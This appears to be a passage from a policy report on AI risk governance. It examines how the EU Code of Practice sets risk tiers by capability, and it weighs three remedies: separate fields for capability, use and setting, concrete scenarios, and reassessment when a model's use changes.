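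Suppose a provider places a model in its "unacceptable" tier for manipulation once the model changes the minds of 10% of participants in a controlled experiment. Its new model changes the minds of 8%, so it stays below that tier. If 100,000 people read the model's arguments and respond as the participants did, 8,000 change their minds. If 50 million people read them the week before a close election, 4 million do. The model's tier is the same in both cases because it depends only on capability. It also stays the same when society becomes better or worse at protecting itself, as the banks did in the earlier voice-cloning example.

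The Code limits this problem by requiring the provider's decision to take account of the evidence from its whole analysis, including its estimates of probability and severity. The decision must also include a safety margin for changes in the sources of risk. A careful provider would therefore consider the election, but another could use a capability score with a small margin and mention the election in only one sentence of its report.

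Capabilities are a good basis for tiers because a provider can measure them before release, whereas it can only forecast the number of users. If a low forecast could put a model in a safer tier, a company in a hurry to release it would have an incentive to underestimate its users. CSET considers it critical that providers fix measurable tiers in advance, because this prevents them from adjusting their risk tolerance just before a launch.

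For some risks, the number of users matters little. One competent group could cause a catastrophe with a model that helps it make a biological weapon, even if the model has only 200 users. Capability tiers therefore suit weapons and major cyberattacks better than manipulation, whose harm depends on how many people the model reaches and whom they trust.

For risks outside the four specified ones, the Code lets a provider choose another criterion if tiers are unsuitable. The salary chatbot's provider could accept a total loss of at most €1 million a year. If 12,500 women each lost the full difference between the advice to men and the advice to women, that difference could be no more than €80. If the number of women affected doubled, the limit would fall to €40. This criterion takes the chatbot's reach into account, but the provider can use it only because discrimination is no longer a specified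 risk. The provider would still have to define tiers by capability for the four risks that every signatory must assess.

### What providers have published

In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of advanced AI, according to Bengio and colleagues. They usually describe what a company will do as its models become more capable, for example when a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber risk.

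A framework of this kind isn't evidence that a company has assessed particular settings. In July 2025, CSET described reviews which found that almost no companies had defined how much risk they would accept. In one review, fewer than half of the firms reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. These findings predate most of the companies' work under the Code, so practice may have improved.

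The Code now requires a separate report on each model. In it, the provider must describe how people have used the model, how it expects them to use it and what it has assumed about the products others will build. This is the right information for judging whether the assessment fits a setting, but the report goes to the AI Office. The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A hospital in Latvia may therefore be unable to find out whether the provider tested a model in Latvian or assumed that a nurse would check its answers.

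The Canadian investigation of Grok found that xAI had listed sexualised deepfakes as a risk but still missed the danger, because it hadn't considered that people would use Grok publicly on X or how many users there would be. Adding more categories to the list would not have fixed this, though one company's failure doesn't show that others make the same mistake.

### Separate fields for capability, use and setting

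One possible fix is to describe each risk in several fields instead of giving it a single name. The entry for the salary bias could list the capability as "personal advice", the use as "pay negotiation" and the setting as "a country where most people negotiate their own pay". The same chatbot would do much less harm in a country where unions and employers agree on most salaries, and a regulator could see this by comparing the entries.

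Some taxonomies already separate fields in a similar way. The AI Risk Repository classifies risks by cause and by subject, as Irigoyen and colleagues explain. The causal part covers whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional and when it happened. The first draft of the Code also described the nature of a risk separately from its type, with entries for speed, visibility and intent. None of these fields covers where people use the system or how well they can recover from an error.

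A drawback of combining capabilities, uses and settings is the number of combinations. With 20 capabilities, 50 uses and 30 settings, there would be 30,000. A specialist spending an hour on each would need about 18 years at 1,700 hours a year. In practice a company would assess only the combinations it considered important, so it could still overlook the same ones as before. People might also fill in the fields differently, with one recording "used by teenagers" as a use and another as a setting.

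Separate fields are therefore more useful as a record of what a company has assessed than as a guide to what it should assess. An AI Office official reading 40 completed entries could notice that the assessors had always assumed users were English-speaking adults with a doctor nearby.

### Scenarios for each category

A second way to improve the list is to attach a few concrete scenarios to every category. Novelli and colleagues proposed assessing whole systems this way, and the Code already requires scenarios for each systemic risk a provider identifies. A scenario can link causes that would otherwise be recorded in separate fields. For example, the chatbot gives a graduate a low salary figure, her future employer uses the same chatbot to decide what to offer, and the two answers seem to confirm each other.

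Scenarios are also useful for risks that arise only when several AI systems interact. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) developed its taxonomy partly from scenarios. Its categories include harmful coalitions between AI agents and simple problems that combine into complex ones. The taxonomy is not specific to any field, so some of its risks may not occur in every field. A power company would have to work out whether its AI agents could form a harmful coalition and how that would affect the grid.

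Writing good scenarios takes specialists and, preferably, people who know the setting. Three scenarios for each of 13 categories make 39. If each took a team of four a week, the total would be 156 person-weeks, or about three years of work for one person. A small provider might not be able to afford this, although several companies could share the cost.

The Code lets each provider choose an appropriate number of scenarios and level of detail, so a provider could write only scenarios that its safeguards handle well. If the AI Office published a common set instead, results would be easier to compare, but providers might prepare for those scenarios and neglect others. Vivid scenarios can also seem more likely than they are, so one about a rogue agent could get more attention than one in which 12,500 workers are paid slightly less.

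### Reassessment when use changes

The third repair is to keep the list but repeat the assessment when people start to use a model differently. The Code partly does this by requiring a provider to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. One example of such grounds is a material change in how the model is used. The chatbot's provider might therefore have to update its report if a government employment service adopted the chatbot for all its clients.

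A routine update is also due every six months for a provider's most capable models, but the provider can skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed. An increase in users therefore doesn't by itself make the routine update compulsory. To see that an update was needed, the provider would have to recognise that the increase had undermined its earlier justification, which is harder than following a six-month schedule.

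A numerical trigger would be clearer. Suppose a chatbot grows from 1 million to 50 million users. The provider would have to reassess it five times if the trigger were a doubling of users, but only once, at 10 million, if the trigger were a tenfold increase. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model tests, so the first rule could require 100 days of testing and the second 20. If the growth happened within six months, testing under the first rule would take up most of that time.

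A version that takes less work would repeat only the parts of the assessment that the change affects. Having more users changes the estimated losses from biased salary advice, but not whether the model can help make a weapon. If the employment service adopts the chatbot, the provider may also need new tests, because unemployed people could feel obliged to follow the chatbot's advice.

Reassessment always comes after the change, so it is a poor protection against irreversible harms. It also requires monitoring how people use the model, which can threaten their privacy. Monitoring is harder for providers that let anyone download their models, because they usually can't count the users or see what they do. The first draft of the Code left open how such providers could monitor their models. The final text suggests watching public forums, software repositories and social media for patterns of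 use. That might reveal a popular new hacking tool, but probably not a salary adviser on a company's private network.
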